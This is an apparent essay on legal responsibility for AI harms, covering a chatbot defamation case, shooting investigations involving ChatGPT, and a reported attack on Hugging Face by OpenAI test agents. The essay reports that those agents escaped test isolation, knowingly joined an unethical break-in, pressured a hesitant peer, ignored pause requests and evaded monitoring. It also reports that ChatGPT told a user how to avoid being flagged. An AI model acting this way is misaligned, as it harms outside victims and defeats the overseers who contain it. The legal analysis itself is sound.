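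Walters's lawyers would ask whether ChatGPT's training rewarded a confident answer over an admission that it didn't know, and whether the program had any check on accusations against real people. If OpenAI had seen in its tests that the training encouraged invented accusations, and had kept it because users liked the answers, a court could infer recklessness. OpenAI would point to its warnings and its work on hallucination. Walters didn't challenge that evidence, so OpenAI would probably win on the actual record.

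The approach works best for features that somebody chose. If a guard dog attacks on command, you can infer a lot about how its owner trained it. But if the dog can smell a burglar in the garden, it doesn't follow that the owner knew the burglar was there. A chatbot's ability to predict is more like the dog's sense of smell. The model may contain information that an accusation is baseless, even if its developers have never heard of it.

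If a court treated the model's foresight as OpenAI's anyway, it would impute knowledge to the company, much as Gervais and Nay suggest. Otherwise, the court would need separate evidence of what the developers knew, which was Walters's original problem. So the proposal is more useful for finding evidence of fault than for proving fault.

### What each party knew about its own part

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers: choosing what the system should optimise, training it, deploying it, prompting it, and dealing with problems afterwards. He would grade each party by what it knew or should have known about its own layer, using the familiar scale from purpose down to negligence. A court would ask whether the conduct was that party's own, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and how large the party's share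 should be.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Someone who makes a die with the same number on every side knows what it will show, while the maker of an ordinary die doesn't know the result of any one roll but knows the odds because he designed them. Hilbert thinks OpenAI is responsible in the same way for the range of answers its model can give.

OpenAI acted at most of the layers in Walters's case. It chose the objective, trained the model and offered it to the public, and it knew that the model sometimes invented things. Riehl supplied the prompts. He behaved well, because he distrusted the answer, checked it and didn't publish it. If he had published the story without checking, he would deserve much of the blame, since he had seen the warnings and knew the program sometimes invented things. OpenAI's share would depend on what more it could reasonably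 have done to prevent false accusations, and would be larger if Walters had complained and OpenAI had done nothing.

Hilbert's approach fits the different parties well, but he overstates how much they intended. He says that people make deliberate choices at every layer, so the chain of human intention never breaks. But Bob also lit his fire deliberately, and that doesn't mean he intended to destroy the car. In practice, Hilbert mostly grades how well each party could foresee the harm.

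The main weakness is that a party can foresee harm in general without foreseeing any particular case. Suppose a chatbot answers a billion questions a week and falsely accuses a real person of a crime in one answer out of ten million. Its makers can be practically certain that it will falsely accuse about a hundred people next week, without knowing whom. Hilbert thinks it can be enough that a company chose to run a foreseeable risk of that kind of output. Cason held that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes.

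That sounds like knowledge under the *Model Penal Code*, but it would be odd to blame the company for knowingly libelling a hundred people. A firm that builds hundreds of tower blocks can be almost certain that a worker will eventually die on one of its sites. We don't accuse it of knowingly killing him if it took every reasonable precaution, though we do blame it if it saved money on scaffolding. So knowing the error rate doesn't prove fault by itself, but it means the company can't excuse a missing precaution by saying it had never heard of the victim.

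Someone who sues an AI company would usually struggle to prove that it failed to take a precaution, because the company controls the model and the records. Hilbert acknowledges this and suggests that courts presume a defect whenever a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. OpenAI's unchallenged expert might still have persuaded Cason that OpenAI took adequate care. But a plaintiff like Wolf River would no longer have to find the flaw in a model that it can't inspect.

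## The Florida State University shooting: what a chatbot was told and what its company knew

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI. He said the accused gunman, a student named Phoenix Ikner, had consulted ChatGPT before the attack. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI read his messages until after the shooting.

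### The investigation

Prosecutors believe ChatGPT advised Ikner about weapons and about when and where he would find the most people, Newsday reports. More than 200 AI messages are in evidence in his case (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*). Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

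OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said that the program gave factual answers containing information widely available in public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. She also said that the company contacted the authorities about Ikner's account after the shooting.

Uthmeier admitted he was in "uncharted territory" and promised to look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". His office demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. It also asked for organisation charts, a list of the employees who worked on ChatGPT, and the company's public statements about the shooting. These records could show what OpenAI's managers expected some users to do. In the published list of demands, his office didn't ask whether any employee or automated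 system had noticed Ikner's account, though a record of that would be the most direct evidence that the company knew about him.

As of early December 2026, prosecutors appear not to have charged OpenAI. Uthmeier has filed a civil suit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged deceptive practices and harm to Floridians. In September he proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (Espy, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, 2026). The proposal suggests some doubt about whether existing law covers such companies. Later that month he asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside supervision. According to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*, he also wants OpenAI to stop attributing human characteristics to ChatGPT, which is somewhat at odds with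 his remark about murder.

Survivors and victims' families have sued as well. In response to one suit, OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In November, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the amended claims, as Mathur-Ashton reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026).

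Ikner's own trial should begin on 8 June 2027. His lawyers have asked for the evidence from the ChatGPT investigation, including anything relevant to his sentence, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*. The state is seeking the death penalty, and his lawyers may hope to persuade a jury that ChatGPT shares the blame. But sharing blame doesn't always reduce it, since two people who plan a murder together can each be fully guilty.

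### What helping a crime requires

Uthmeier's office says that under Florida law anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as responsible as the person who commits it. This summary leaves out the helper's state of mind. A shopkeeper who sells a man a ladder doesn't become a burglar when the man later uses it to climb through somebody's window. Florida judges normally tell jurors that a helper must have consciously intended the crime to happen. The *Model Penal Code* requires the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime, so a person who is certain his help will lead to the crime may still not be an accomplice if he doesn't want it to happen.

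The defence lawyer Laura Sheppard thinks OpenAI's developers would have a defence similar to Lauria's in the California case *People v. Lauria* (1967) (*Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, 2026). Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, but he gave them no special treatment and didn't charge them more. The court held that knowingly helping them wasn't criminal unless he intended to further the crime. But prostitution was only a misdemeanour, and the court left open whether knowledge alone might be enough for a more serious crime, so someone who knowingly helped a mass murderer could not count on the same leniency.

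A friend of the gunman who understood the plan and kept answering questions would also have trouble persuading a jury that he hadn't wanted the murders to happen, because few people would do that unless they meant to help. Uthmeier's comparison depends on inferring intent from the answers, and that inference is much weaker for ChatGPT because it answers almost everyone about almost everything. Bob, who burned his garage for the insurance, wouldn't have burned it without the payout. ChatGPT would presumably have answered the same questions even if no shooting could have followed, so by that test it didn't intend one.

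OpenAI's point that the answers were factual doesn't help its defense much. A lookout who truthfully tells a burglar that the owners have gone out is still helping him, even if anyone in the street could have seen them leave. Because the information was public, ChatGPT's help may have made little difference, but an accomplice's help doesn't usually have to be essential. OpenAI would do better to argue that ChatGPT didn't understand what it was helping with.

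### What ChatGPT could have understood

Uthmeier spoke of "a person on the other end of that screen", but the comparison depends on which person we imagine. A shop assistant asked about ammunition would have no particular reason to worry, and neither would a porter asked when the student union is busiest. A roommate who heard both questions would have more reason to worry, especially if Ikner had also asked him how the country would react to a shooting at the university. Sheppard reports that Ikner asked ChatGPT that question on the day of the attack.

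Even the roommate might only have suspected a shooting. If he thought there was a serious risk of one and answered anyway, he would be reckless, but in most places recklessness isn't enough to make someone an accomplice to murder. Sheppard thinks the gunman had made his intentions clear. If other messages stated a plan outright, Uthmeier's comparison is much stronger, but the questions she describes only suggest a plan.

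Whether ChatGPT was more like the porter or the roommate depends partly on how Ikner's messages were split between conversations. The messages look like a plan when a prosecutor reads them in order. But if Ikner asked the worrying questions in separate conversations and nothing carried over, ChatGPT answered each one without access to the others. It may have had notes from his earlier conversations if he had a memory feature switched on.

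If the questions did come in one conversation, ChatGPT had the relevant information but may not have connected it. Researchers who look for beliefs in a model ask whether it uses the information when it answers, and investigators could check this by re-running the conversation without the question about a shooting. If the answers stayed the same, the model probably made no use of that question. If the original answers were noticeably more guarded than the new ones, the model had detected some danger and helped anyway, which would be the worst result for OpenAI.

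Investigators would also need to avoid hindsight, since everyone who reads the messages already knows about the shooting. A fairer test would mix them with conversations from hunters, crime novelists and students frightened of shootings, and see whether readers who haven't heard of the case can pick out the dangerous one. If they can't, it would be hard to say that ChatGPT should have.

The friendly tone of ChatGPT's replies is weak evidence that it approved of the crime, because it writes that way about most things. El Financiero's *La IA, el crimen y el castigo* (2026) retells the story of three sows that killed a swineherd's son in a French village in 1379. The authorities also tried the rest of the herd as accomplices, because the pigs had rushed to the scene and their squeals and aggression supposedly showed that they approved. The court sentenced them all to death. It was right to think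 that an accomplice should approve of the crime, but the squealing was similarly weak evidence of approval.

Sheppard accepts that current law doesn't cover a chatbot, because a chatbot has no desire for a crime to succeed. She wants prosecutors to be able to charge the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind when a chatbot has full knowledge of a highly foreseeable crime and still produces answers that clearly help. Her proposal would make knowledge enough and drop the requirement that saved Lauria, a wish to further the crime. That might be a good rule for murder, but then it should apply to people as well. She doesn't say whom the courts would punish. They can't imprison ChatGPT, so they would probably punish OpenAI, and it would be unfair to convict the company of murder without asking what it knew.

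### Adding up what employees know

Companies learn most things through their employees. If a foreman notices a crack in a boiler, courts will usually say that his company knows about it, even if he never tells the directors. Some courts count only the knowledge of the senior people who direct the company. Neither rule would help Florida if nobody at OpenAI saw Ikner's messages before the shooting.

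A much broader rule comes from *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Federal law required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that in a single visit, using several cheques that were each for a smaller amount. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew part of the reporting rules and two others knew the rest, the bank knew all of them. The jury convicted the bank, and the appeals court approved the judge's instruction. It noted that companies divide their work into small parts, and thought they shouldn't escape liability because no single employee understood the whole.

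Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine. It removes a reason for companies to keep departments from talking to each other, but it also treats a company as knowing conclusions that nobody has drawn. If I know that the last train leaves at six and you know that it is five to six, neither of us knows that we need to run. Combining facts also can't create a guilty purpose. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to apply the doctrine in a case about false claims for government money, because it could make a company liable for fraud even if no employee had a guilty mind.

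The case against the bank may not have needed the doctrine, because the jury could also find that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty to report, which is a better reason to blame it. A company that has a duty to bring certain facts together is at fault if it fails to do so, even if nobody knew what those facts showed together. OpenAI denies that it had a comparable duty to watch for people like Ikner.

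Even the collective knowledge doctrine covers only what employees know, so Florida would have to persuade a court to treat ChatGPT as something like an employee. One argument for this is that ChatGPT deals with the public on OpenAI's behalf, as a clerk would, and a company shouldn't be able to avoid knowing things by replacing its clerks with software. But a clerk can tell his manager what he hears. A conversation that stays between ChatGPT and a user is more like a theft recorded by a security camera. The shop has the recording, but nobody there knows about the theft until someone watches it or an alarm goes off.

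For a charge as serious as murder, then, information that reached only the model shouldn't count as OpenAI's knowledge. The majority in *Quoine* would probably agree, since it looked at what the programmer knew, and ChatGPT's programmers had presumably never heard of Ikner. OpenAI could still be negligent for not having a better warning system.

### A formula for what a company knows

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, would count much more as the company's knowledge. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if he relies on it as others rely on memory. Perrier applies this idea to a company's databases and AI systems. He thinks what a company knows depends on how quickly it can get an answer and how reliable that answer is.

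He gives each method of finding something out a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + *T*/*τ*) × (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)

Here *T* is the time the method takes and *τ* is a reference time that depends on the context. The three error rates are for retrieving the information (*a*), any summary an AI system writes (*b*), and the final check (*c*). The formula assumes these errors are independent. A company's score is the score of its best method, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold that depends on the stakes.

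Imagine that OpenAI wants to find out whether a particular user is planning an attack, and that the reference time is 24 hours. An automated search takes one hour, with error rates of 10%, 5% and 20%. Employees who read the messages themselves take 24 hours. They rely on the same search, so they also have a 10% retrieval error, but they don't need a summary and their final judgment is wrong only 5% of the time. With these invented numbers, the scores are:

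Automated search: 1 / (1 + 1/24) × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.66

Employees: 1 / (1 + 24/24) × 0.90 × 1.00 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43

OpenAI's score is therefore 0.66, so OpenAI would count as knowing at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.8. If a court instead chose a reference time of one hour, the automated search would score 0.34 and OpenAI would fail both thresholds. Perrier leaves the right values to future research, so for now a lawyer could get almost any answer by choosing them to suit the case.

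Perrier then matches the scores to legal categories. A company has actual knowledge only if it ran a sufficiently good method. If it had such a method and didn't use it, it has constructive knowledge, meaning the law treats it as knowing what it should have found out. If the check required few resources and was nearly certain to be right, and the company deliberately avoided it, that is evidence of wilful blindness. In one of his examples, a regulator warns a financial firm about certain suspicious transactions. A simple search would find them in seconds, but a manager tells the staff not to run new searches until the next audit.

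This is the most useful part of the proposal, because ignorance is harder to excuse when a few seconds' work would have ended it. But the firm in the example had a warning, whereas OpenAI may have had no reason to ask about Ikner rather than any of its hundreds of millions of other users. The formula measures only how easily a company could answer a question once somebody has thought of it.

The formula also ignores what the answer is. In another of Perrier's examples, a manufacturer's monitoring system tests whether a medical device fails less than 0.05% of the time, and finds a failure rate of 0.1%. He says this result gives a low score to the claim that the device is safe. But the system is as fast and reliable as before, so by his formula the score should stay high.

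The formula also works poorly for rare events because it doesn't separate missed cases from false alarms. Hardly anyone is planning a massacre, so a program that instantly answered "no" for every user would almost never be wrong. It could score close to 1 even though it would miss every user who was planning one.

A high score doesn't show that a search would be acceptable, either. Many people tell chatbots things they wouldn't want a company's employees to read, and a court should consider this before blaming the company for not looking. A score also can't show that the company meant to help with the crime, as an accomplice must. Perrier has tried the formula only in what he calls a toy simulation, in which two imaginary firms searched 62 invented documents for the answers to four questions. He designed the simulation to produce clear differences between the firms, so it illustrates the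 idea but isn't evidence that courts could use the formula.

### Tumbler Ridge, where people had looked

In a Canadian case, OpenAI's staff had looked at the shooter's posts before the attack. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI has confirmed that it identified and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but that a second account stayed active, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. According to Michigan Public, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged her posts and that employees were worried enough to consider alerting the police, but the company decided not to.

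OpenAI says her messages didn't meet its standard for telling the police, which was an imminent and credible risk, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). In April, Altman published a letter regretting that nobody had alerted the police. The British Columbia government has sued OpenAI in California for negligence, claiming that one call to the police could have prevented the killings, as Owen reported in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

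If employees read and discussed the posts, the ordinary rule treats what they learned at work as OpenAI's knowledge, and a court needs no new theory of corporate knowledge. It also matters much less whether ChatGPT understood anything, since people did. A court can ask the reviewers what they thought and read what they wrote to each other at the time. Capriel reported in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (2026) that British Columbia considers the company's internal review records and the shooter's messages among the most important evidence.

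The reviewers may still have known much less than the lawsuits suggest. They saw the posts eight months before the attack. Global News cites a Mother Jones report that the banned account had discussed attacking a well-known shopping mall, which is not where the killings took place. So OpenAI probably didn't know that Van Rootselaar would attack the school, but it knew that a user had alarmed its own staff. A court can ask whether it was reasonable only to close her account.

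That depends on what the posts said and how many others were like them. If thousands of people write equally violent things and almost none of them act, reporting them all would send the police to many harmless people. But OpenAI's standard seems strict, because a believable threat to kill someone next year wouldn't count as imminent. The company does sometimes report users. According to La Nación, it alerted the FBI to a man in Florida who had used ChatGPT to detail violent plans against his former partner.

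Ignoring a danger is also different from helping to cause it. A neighbour who hears threats through the wall and doesn't call the police has usually committed no crime. British Columbia accuses OpenAI of negligence, so it doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company wanted to help a killer. It therefore has to prove much less than prosecutors would for a murder charge in Florida, although it has better evidence of what OpenAI's employees knew.

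The second account makes the case even harder to judge. Mother Jones also reported that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to avoid getting flagged. If so, the program had information that should have worried anyone who read it, while the employees who remembered the first account may not have known that she was back. Someone would have had to connect the two pieces of information, as at the Bank of New England. OpenAI had a stronger reason to try here than in Ikner's case, because it had already decided that she shouldn't be using ChatGPT.

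OpenAI looks worse over Tumbler Ridge than over Florida State partly because its monitoring worked better in the Tumbler Ridge case. As with Anthropic's search for break-ins, a company shouldn't be worse off for having looked. Whether or not it looked, a court should ask what a careful company would have checked and what it would have done about what it found.

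## The Hugging Face attack: dividing blame among many agents and people

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Roughly 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. As with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, some of OpenAI's employees had seen warning signs. This time, though, hundreds of copies of OpenAI's own software did the harm.

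### Who knew what

OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. It ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have and intended them to work separately, without internet access. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that the attackers were its own agents.

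The agents had the most direct knowledge of the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents joined in although they realised it was out of scope and unethical. That is worse than what we know of the Claude models that broke into real companies, because those models mostly seemed to think they had permission or that nothing was real.

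The agents did make one mistake, in thinking that the test was scored more strictly than it was. Because of it, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and the attack did nothing for their results. The mistake hardly excuses them, because breaking in is wrong even when the intruder gains nothing.

Knowledge was more scattered among OpenAI's employees. In late May, one team noticed an agent trying to contact others and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the agents but decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of that response didn't realise the agents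 were in contact with one another. The security team fixed the faults it had found, and the tests resumed.

None of these people seems to have known that the agents would attack Hugging Face. But the team in May had seen that agents could reach both each other and the internet, the two things OpenAI was trying to prevent. As with Tumbler Ridge, a court probably wouldn't need the collective knowledge doctrine to say that OpenAI knew agents could do this.

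Other people at OpenAI could have known more than they did. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Whoever set up the test could have guessed that some tasks were impossible and considered what a very persistent agent would do when given one. The people who trained the main model could have noticed that it sometimes earned rewards for getting around restrictions. OpenAI learned this only when it reviewed the records later.

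Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at the week of the attack, and agreed that OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. Their remit covered how the agents reasoned, but not OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation. So we have independent evidence about what the agents thought, but we rely mostly on OpenAI for what its employees knew.

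### Seven hundred wrongdoers, or two, or one?

We have to count the agents before we can divide the blame among them. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same investigation attributes roughly 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

There is a good case for counting 700 wrongdoers. Each agent was a separate run with its own task and knew only what it had found itself or heard from others. Each had to decide for itself whether to join, and they didn't all decide the same way. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active at the height of the attack joined quickly, which leaves up to about 50 that held back or joined later. If one identical twin robs a bank and the other stays at home, we don't blame both. Burgess (2026) similarly argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial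 Intelligence* that a cloned human being would be an independent agent and not the responsibility of the original.

But twins have had separate lives, whereas copies of a model start out exactly alike. If more than nine in ten copies join an attack when they get the chance, the explanation probably lies in the model and not in any one run. The remedy also applies to the model. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the internal model's weights, the numbers that all its copies share, which affected the copies that had held back as much as the ones that had joined. If each model counts as one agent, then the attack had two wrongdoers, one of which was responsible for nearly all of it.

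We could also blame the whole group as one wrongdoer, as we often blame companies and armies, but it seems less unified than a company. The agents did divide up the work, and some were willing to fail their own tasks to help the rest. But a company has settled ways of making decisions, and this group was three days old when the attack took off. Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. When one agent hesitated because it thought it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes, which looks more like one accomplice pressuring another than a single mind making a decision.

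How many agents we should count seems to depend on what we want to know. We have to look at single runs to learn what an agent knew, but the model is a better place to look for how little it cared about a stranger's property, since training shaped that attitude in every copy.

The number 700 partly reflects how OpenAI set up its test. Engineers can give a long job to one agent or split it among 50 agents that pass their work on to each other, and the harm may be the same either way. A gang of 700 people is alarming partly because each person separately turned to crime, whereas 700 copies of a model that do the same thing may all be showing the same fault.

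### How much the outcome depended on each party

Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened without the accused's actions. This test works badly when more people take part than the harm required. If a committee of 11 votes unanimously to dump waste in a river, any one member could have voted the other way without changing the result, so by this test nobody is responsible.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a solution in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They count the fewest other changes needed before the outcome would depend on the person in question. If that number is *k*, then

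responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1).

After a vote of 11–0, five other members would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before a given member's vote could change the result. So *k* is 5, and each member's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six in the majority could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. The five who voted against have no responsibility for the result.

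If any one of the 700 agents could have carried out the attack alone, the other 699 would have had to drop out before the attack depended on any particular agent, so each agent's responsibility would be 1/700. Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved things together that they couldn't have achieved alone. If the attack needed at least 500 agents, for example, 200 others would have had to drop out before it depended on any particular agent, and each agent's responsibility would be 1/201.

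If we count models instead of copies, the internal model's responsibility is 1, because a better-behaved internal model would have prevented the attack. This assumes that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't have managed it alone. So a lawyer could change the figure by a factor of hundreds by choosing what to count as an agent.

The formula also seems to reward people for finding accomplices. Imagine a committee member who casts the deciding vote and then persuades his five opponents to vote with him. The result changes from 6–5 to 11–0, and the responsibility for his vote falls from 1 to 1/6. But the outcome still depended on his vote and his persuasion taken together, because without both the motion would have failed 5–6. We should judge ringleaders among the agents the same way. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and some of the agents it instructed passed work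 on to others. Its responsibility should include what all these agents did because of it.

### How much each party should have worried

So far the calculation leaves out what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern include this by defining blame as expected responsibility. They work out how responsible the agent would be in each situation it thought possible before it acted, then average the results, weighted by how likely the agent thought each situation was.

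One of their examples is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The man with it is fully responsible for the death, and the other nine aren't responsible at all. But each of the ten thought there was a one in ten chance that the bullet was his, so each has a blame of 1/10.

In a simplified version of a test that goes wrong, an AI agent sends an attack over a connection that may or may not be live. The connection turns out to be live, and the attack damages a real company. An engineer could have cut the connection, a colleague monitoring the test could have stopped it, and the agent could have refrained from attacking.

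Any of the three could have prevented this alone, so each has a responsibility of 1 if the connection is live. If it is dead there is no harm, and their responsibility is 0. Suppose the engineer thought there was a 10% chance that it was live, the monitor thought 2%, and the agent thought 95%. Suppose also that each expected the others to do nothing. With these invented numbers, their blame is:

Engineer: 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10

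Monitor: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02

AI agent: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

These figures add up to 1.07, but they don't need to add up to 1, because one party's blame doesn't reduce anyone else's. If all three had been certain that the connection was live, each would have had a blame of 1, for a total of 3. Even if a company shows that its agent knew what it was doing, the engineer's figure stays at 0.10.

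His figure depends on what he expected the others to do. If he had been 90% sure that his colleague would stop the test in time, his blame would fall to 0.01. This is fair if he had good reason to rely on her. But in a company with many layers of checks, everyone could rely on someone else, and everyone's calculated blame would be close to zero.

A more serious problem is that ignorance reduces blame. The monitor gets the least blame, perhaps because she wasn't watching closely. Chockler and Halpern recognise this problem and give the example of a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. If the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous, he has no blame when judged by his own beliefs, but a court may care more about what he ought to have believed. Suppose that a careful monitor would have read the logs and put the chance of a live connection at 60%. By that standard, the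 monitor's blame is 0.60.

This second calculation is close to the law of negligence. A court still has to make the difficult judgment of what a careful person in her position would have believed. For OpenAI's on-call staff in June, that judgment might depend heavily on whether they should have known what their colleagues had seen in May.

### What a group could have prevented

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), Meir Friedenberg and Halpern start with the group's blame instead of each member's. They ask how much the members could have reduced the chance of the harm by acting differently together. They assign the group less blame if this would have been burdensome, and they count coordinating as part of the burden.

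Measuring the blame of a group lets us find blame that we would miss by looking at people one at a time. Suppose that stopping an attack takes two people, an engineer to cut the connection and a security officer to cancel the agents' access. Neither could have helped by acting alone. But if together they could have reduced the chance of harm from 50% to zero without giving anything up, the pair has a blame of 0.5.

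Friedenberg and Halpern divide this blame between the two members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out what a team achieves. A member's share is the average amount they add when they join the group, taken over every possible order of joining. Here the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 0.5. Each member is first in one order and second in the other, so each gets 0.25.

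How hard it was to coordinate matters in this case. We could hardly blame 700 strangers in separate rooms for failing to agree to stop. But the agents were in contact and already organising themselves, so they could have stopped together fairly easily if they had wanted to. OpenAI's team in May could also easily have told the people who handled the incident in July what it had seen.

Unlike Chockler and Halpern's figures, these shares always add up to the blame of the whole group. That makes them better suited to compensation than to guilt, because Hugging Face shouldn't collect the full cost of the same repairs from three people, but people who commit a murder together can each be fully guilty. The method also uses a single set of beliefs about how the harm might happen, so when an agent expects an attack and the staff don't, someone has to choose whose beliefs to use.

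### The nearest human

In practice, people rarely calculate blame and often assign it to whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame when a complicated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

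One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They made bad mistakes, but they had hardly practised for this situation, and years of automation had left them with little experience of flying by hand at that height. This is easy to forget when the recording ends with a pilot doing the wrong thing. Likewise, after the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the backup driver and not the company that had designed a job in which she had almost nothing to do.

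At OpenAI, the obvious people to blame are the staff who were on call on 27 June, because they looked at the alarm and let the test continue. Perhaps they should have stopped it, but the software works much faster than people can read. In July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* quotes the lawyer Everett Lupton, who thinks that nobody can follow every action of an advanced agent and that companies therefore need automatic limits as well as people watching. Deciding whether to have those limits is a job for managers, not the staff on duty.

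Burgess would place the blame differently. He argues that an independent agent can only make promises about its own behaviour, so each party in a chain is responsible for what it accepts from the one before. A language model suggests a command, the agent software decides whether to carry it out, and the tool decides whether to allow it. He holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible, which is sensible. But if each party is responsible for what it accepts, Hugging Face's computers were responsible for accepting the agents' commands, which blames the victim of the attack. Burgess is more helpful when he suggests shifting the blame towards anyone who ran agents under negligent policies.

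People can also blame the AI instead of the humans involved. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, don't think AI can be responsible for anything, but they think we should listen when the public blames AI systems. They treat this blame as a sign of where a system of people and machines has failed.

They distinguish complaints by the problem each one reveals. If people say they don't understand how a system works, its makers have probably explained too little. If people say they couldn't overrule it, somebody has given it decisions that humans should make. If people say it should never have been able to do what it did, it has broken a shared moral rule, and everyone from its designers to its regulators may need to answer for that.

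Killoran and Park apply this to a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families of dead patients claim that an algorithm wrongly denied care. They say the company knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate but kept using it because few patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made the decisions. Anger at the algorithm is useful here if it makes people ask who chose to keep using the algorithm.

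The signal is incomplete because people can only complain about what they have heard of. Nobody outside OpenAI complained in May or June, when a complaint might have helped, because none of them knew. People also condemn accidents that no one could have prevented, so their anger is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish fault.

### What prosecutors would have to prove

A person who did what the agents did would probably be guilty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. But the agents aren't legal persons, and the Act repeatedly refers to acting "knowingly" or "intentionally". Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, says in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* that no company seems to have told its agents to enter another network. He thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the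 company, even if the agent had one.

Blame would be much easier to assign if a human had carried out the attack. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. Employers are generally liable only for what employees do as part of the job, though, and OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test wasn't part of the job. Still, if a firm would be liable for a break-in by an employee working for it, it seems odd to excuse the firm because it used software instead.

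FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that the bureau should pursue people who create models intending to commit a crime. That standard would exclude nearly every accident, however careless. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more broadly that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thinks the department has laws it could use against a company that was reckless in testing its agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to recklessly cause damage, but only if the damage results from intentional access. A prosecutor who could show only that OpenAI was reckless about whether its agents would break in might therefore need a different law.

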